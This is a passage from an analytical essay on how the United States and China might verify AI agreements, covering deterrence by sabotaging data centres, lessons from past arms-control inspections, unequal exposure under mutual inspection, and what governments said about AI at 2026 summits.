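A fortified data centre would weaken this kind of deterrence, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings not to build any, as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They also doubt that fortification would be practical, since building deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They recommend placing large data centres far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

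In the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, the threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections. They compare this kind of mutual observation to the flights under the Treaty on Open Skies. A state with a suspicious-looking building has good reason to prove that the building only serves customers.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same vulnerability as Coe and Vaynman but draw the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues have the better argument for a campus that everyone can already see, because an inspection adds little danger and might prevent a mistaken attack. But their strategy also requires each government to make clear that it is ready to sabotage the other's data centres, and a host is unlikely to show its pump room to engineers from a government that has just done so.

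Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the project complies. They call the idea speculative, and the host would still have to trust the system not to leak anything else.

Deterrence by sabotage also requires finding far more of a rival's chips than verifying a treaty does. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but that is doubtful for sites below about 10 megawatts. In the earlier example of 50 small sites, each with a 5 percent chance of discovery, a verifier would very probably find at least one, which is enough to prove a breach. A saboteur would find two or three on average, and destroying them would leave about 95 percent of the chips running.

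*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising but warns that it could lead to military escalation. It also predicts that sabotage would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage in other ways, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which the article describes as dangerously unstable.

### What happened when states let inspectors in

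The clearest case of spying through inspections is Iraq in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman, relying largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

The inspectors had good reasons to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in those palaces, and the same office protected him from assassins. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

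The recordings are strong evidence because they capture what Iraqi leaders said in private. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, Iraq could have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That claim is much harder to establish, because the United States had made it official policy in 1998 to support Saddam's removal, for reasons that went beyond weapons.

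Iran made a related complaint in 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's Board declared it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and American forces struck three sites on 22 June. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks and suspended cooperation with it. There is no public evidence that inspectors supplied targets, and foreign governments had known about the main sites for years. Still, inspections didn't protect Iran's facilities from attack, and any government considering opening a sensitive facility now knows that.

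Russia used the security argument against New START. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck bases that house Russian strategic bombers. When President Putin suspended the treaty two months later, he accused the West of helping with such attacks and called it absurd that the West also wanted to inspect Russian military sites. He probably had other motives, and the locations of the bases were already known. By then the two sides had carried out 328 inspections under the treaty. The inspections had helped each side check the other's weapons, but they hadn't stopped relations from collapsing.

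Governments also refuse inspections to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government that had exaggerated its AI capabilities could have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

The great powers limited large warships in the 1920s and 1930s because they could check compliance without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies or newspapers would report it. The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies, partly because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers in 1964, but reached a comparable agreement in 1972, once they could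 reliably count missile silos by satellite.

On this evidence, the easiest AI agreement to reach would cap the size of very large data centres. Like battleships, they take a long time to build and are hard to hide. A limit on training runs would be harder to agree on, as with bombers, because chips used to serve customers can quickly be switched to training a forbidden model.

The INF Treaty negotiations are the best evidence that careful design can overcome the security objection. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. From 1986 the Americans asked only for access to a single production plant and for a sensor that could recognise a banned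 missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked.

Soviet leaders also changed their minds about inspections, because they concluded that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. It is less certain whether the inspections made them trust each other, because relations were improving for many other reasons at the time.

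The effect of Open Skies on trust is hard to establish. The number of flights measures only how often members used the treaty. No published study appears to have compared what governments believed about each other before and after the flights. Diplomats who took part often say the flights built confidence, and they may be right, but they have an interest in believing that they did.

The experience of Hungary and Romania gives some support to the diplomats' view. In 1991, when they were at odds over the Hungarian minority in Romania, they signed their own agreement allowing each country four observation flights a year over the other. Relations later improved, but both countries also wanted to join NATO, which gave them a strong reason to settle their disputes.

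The flights over Ukraine had a different purpose. On 6 December 2018, less than two weeks after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, an American plane flew over Ukraine with observers from several allied countries. Ukraine had asked for the flight, which was outside the quotas. Ordinary flights had stopped that year because of Russia's dispute with Georgia. The Pentagon said it had timed the flight to reaffirm its commitment to Ukraine. The flight may have reassured Ukraine, but it was not meant to build trust between Russia and the West.

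Russia left the treaty about two months before the full-scale invasion in February 2022, so we can't tell from the invasion whether observation flights would have given better warning than the satellites did.

### Equal rights and unequal exposure

Two rivals can grant each other identical rights and still benefit unequally. Suppose one state has 100 declared data centres and the other has 25, and each may carry out 20 inspections a year. The state with 100 sites can visit up to 80 percent of its rival's sites, but the rival can visit only 20 percent. A quota of one inspection for every five sites would give both the same coverage. The larger state would then receive 20 visits a year and make only five, which its legislature might find hard to accept.

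A state with excellent satellites learns less from flying over another country than a state without them, but it exposes just as much when it allows flights over its own territory. That is why the United States could give up Open Skies images more easily than most of its European allies could.

A society's openness also affects whether its government wants inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War thought their open society already gave the Soviet Union a great deal of information, so they wanted inspections to learn as much in return. The Soviet Union resisted because it would lose this advantage. The situation with AI is similar, because China can already learn a lot about American data centres from permits, company announcements and local newspapers. The United States would therefore probably learn more than China from a mutual right to inspect.

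But the country with the lead in AI has more secrets to lose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Trump, who claimed a lead of at least a year, said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

China also has reason to hesitate because an American inspector who read serial numbers in a Chinese data centre could identify smuggled chips and help trace who had sold them. Even an honest declaration could expose Chinese companies to American penalties. An agreement could offer an amnesty for every chip that a state declares at the start. Without an amnesty, China would have a strong incentive to leave smuggled chips off its list.

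Quotas slow the loss of secrets but can't undo it. One visit may be enough to learn a building's layout, and later visits add little. A quota better protects things that change, such as guard schedules.

Sharing the images from a flight lets the host see exactly what its rival saw, and gives states without satellites some benefit from the agreement. But each additional recipient could leak the images. An AI agreement might therefore share the original images only between the host and the state that made the flight, and give other members a written finding.

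Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could do the inspections and reveal only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out of its teams, which the UN failed to do in Iraq. Instruments that measure only one thing seem more promising. A sealed power meter or chip reader would serve the same purpose as the missile sensor in the INF Treaty, although each side would need to examine the device before trusting it.

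### Where governments stand

The United States and China discussed AI at three summits in 2026. No official text from any of them appears to mention inspection or verification.

| Summit | What the governments announced | What they said about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue between the two governments on AI | Nothing reported |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for serious incidents | Nothing on which incidents to report or what information to share |
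| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and future "joint guardrails" | No explanation of how either would be monitored |

After the Beijing summit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who said China and the United States needed to work together on AI governance. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that officials had held a first dialogue by the time of the Washington summit, even while Trump publicly rejected guardrails.

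The White House set no starting date for the incident channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). VOA (2026) reported that the channel still wasn't operating a few days before the Shenzhen meeting and that senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly. Even a working channel would give neither side a right to look inside a data centre, and each would learn only what the other chose to report. If an inspection system is set up later, either side could use the channel to ask about a suspicious site before making a formal accusation.

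Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries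 should keep AI under human control.

Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Overflights and data-centre inspections would help little, because satellite images and chip counts cannot show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

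Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he had just said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he is willing to make a deal with China alone. In that case, mutual inspection would suit him better than an international agency.

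China's government speaks more favourably of international institutions. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI. In July 2026 he said AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Neither report mentions a power to inspect, and a government can support a body that sets rules without wanting it to carry out inspections.

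Chinese state media and commentators have been more suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) summarises their view that Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The United States tightened its chip rules in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese official who already sees the talks as a way to hold China back will probably see inspectors the same way.

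Other governments have spoken mainly about supply chains. In November Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration. VOA reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Their customs records could help a verifier trace chips, but the declaration gives no one access to their data centres. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groups, so Beijing may not trust evidence from this group.

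Some AI industry employees went further than their governments in July 2026 by signing a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for tools to pace AI development. Such tools would have to include a way to check on foreign rivals, because neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down just because the other promises to.

Researchers from the United States and China are also working together on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its safety commitments. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, raises the prior question of whether adversaries are willing to negotiate at all. The two countries are now talking but have not publicly agreed on any limit that an inspector could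 check.
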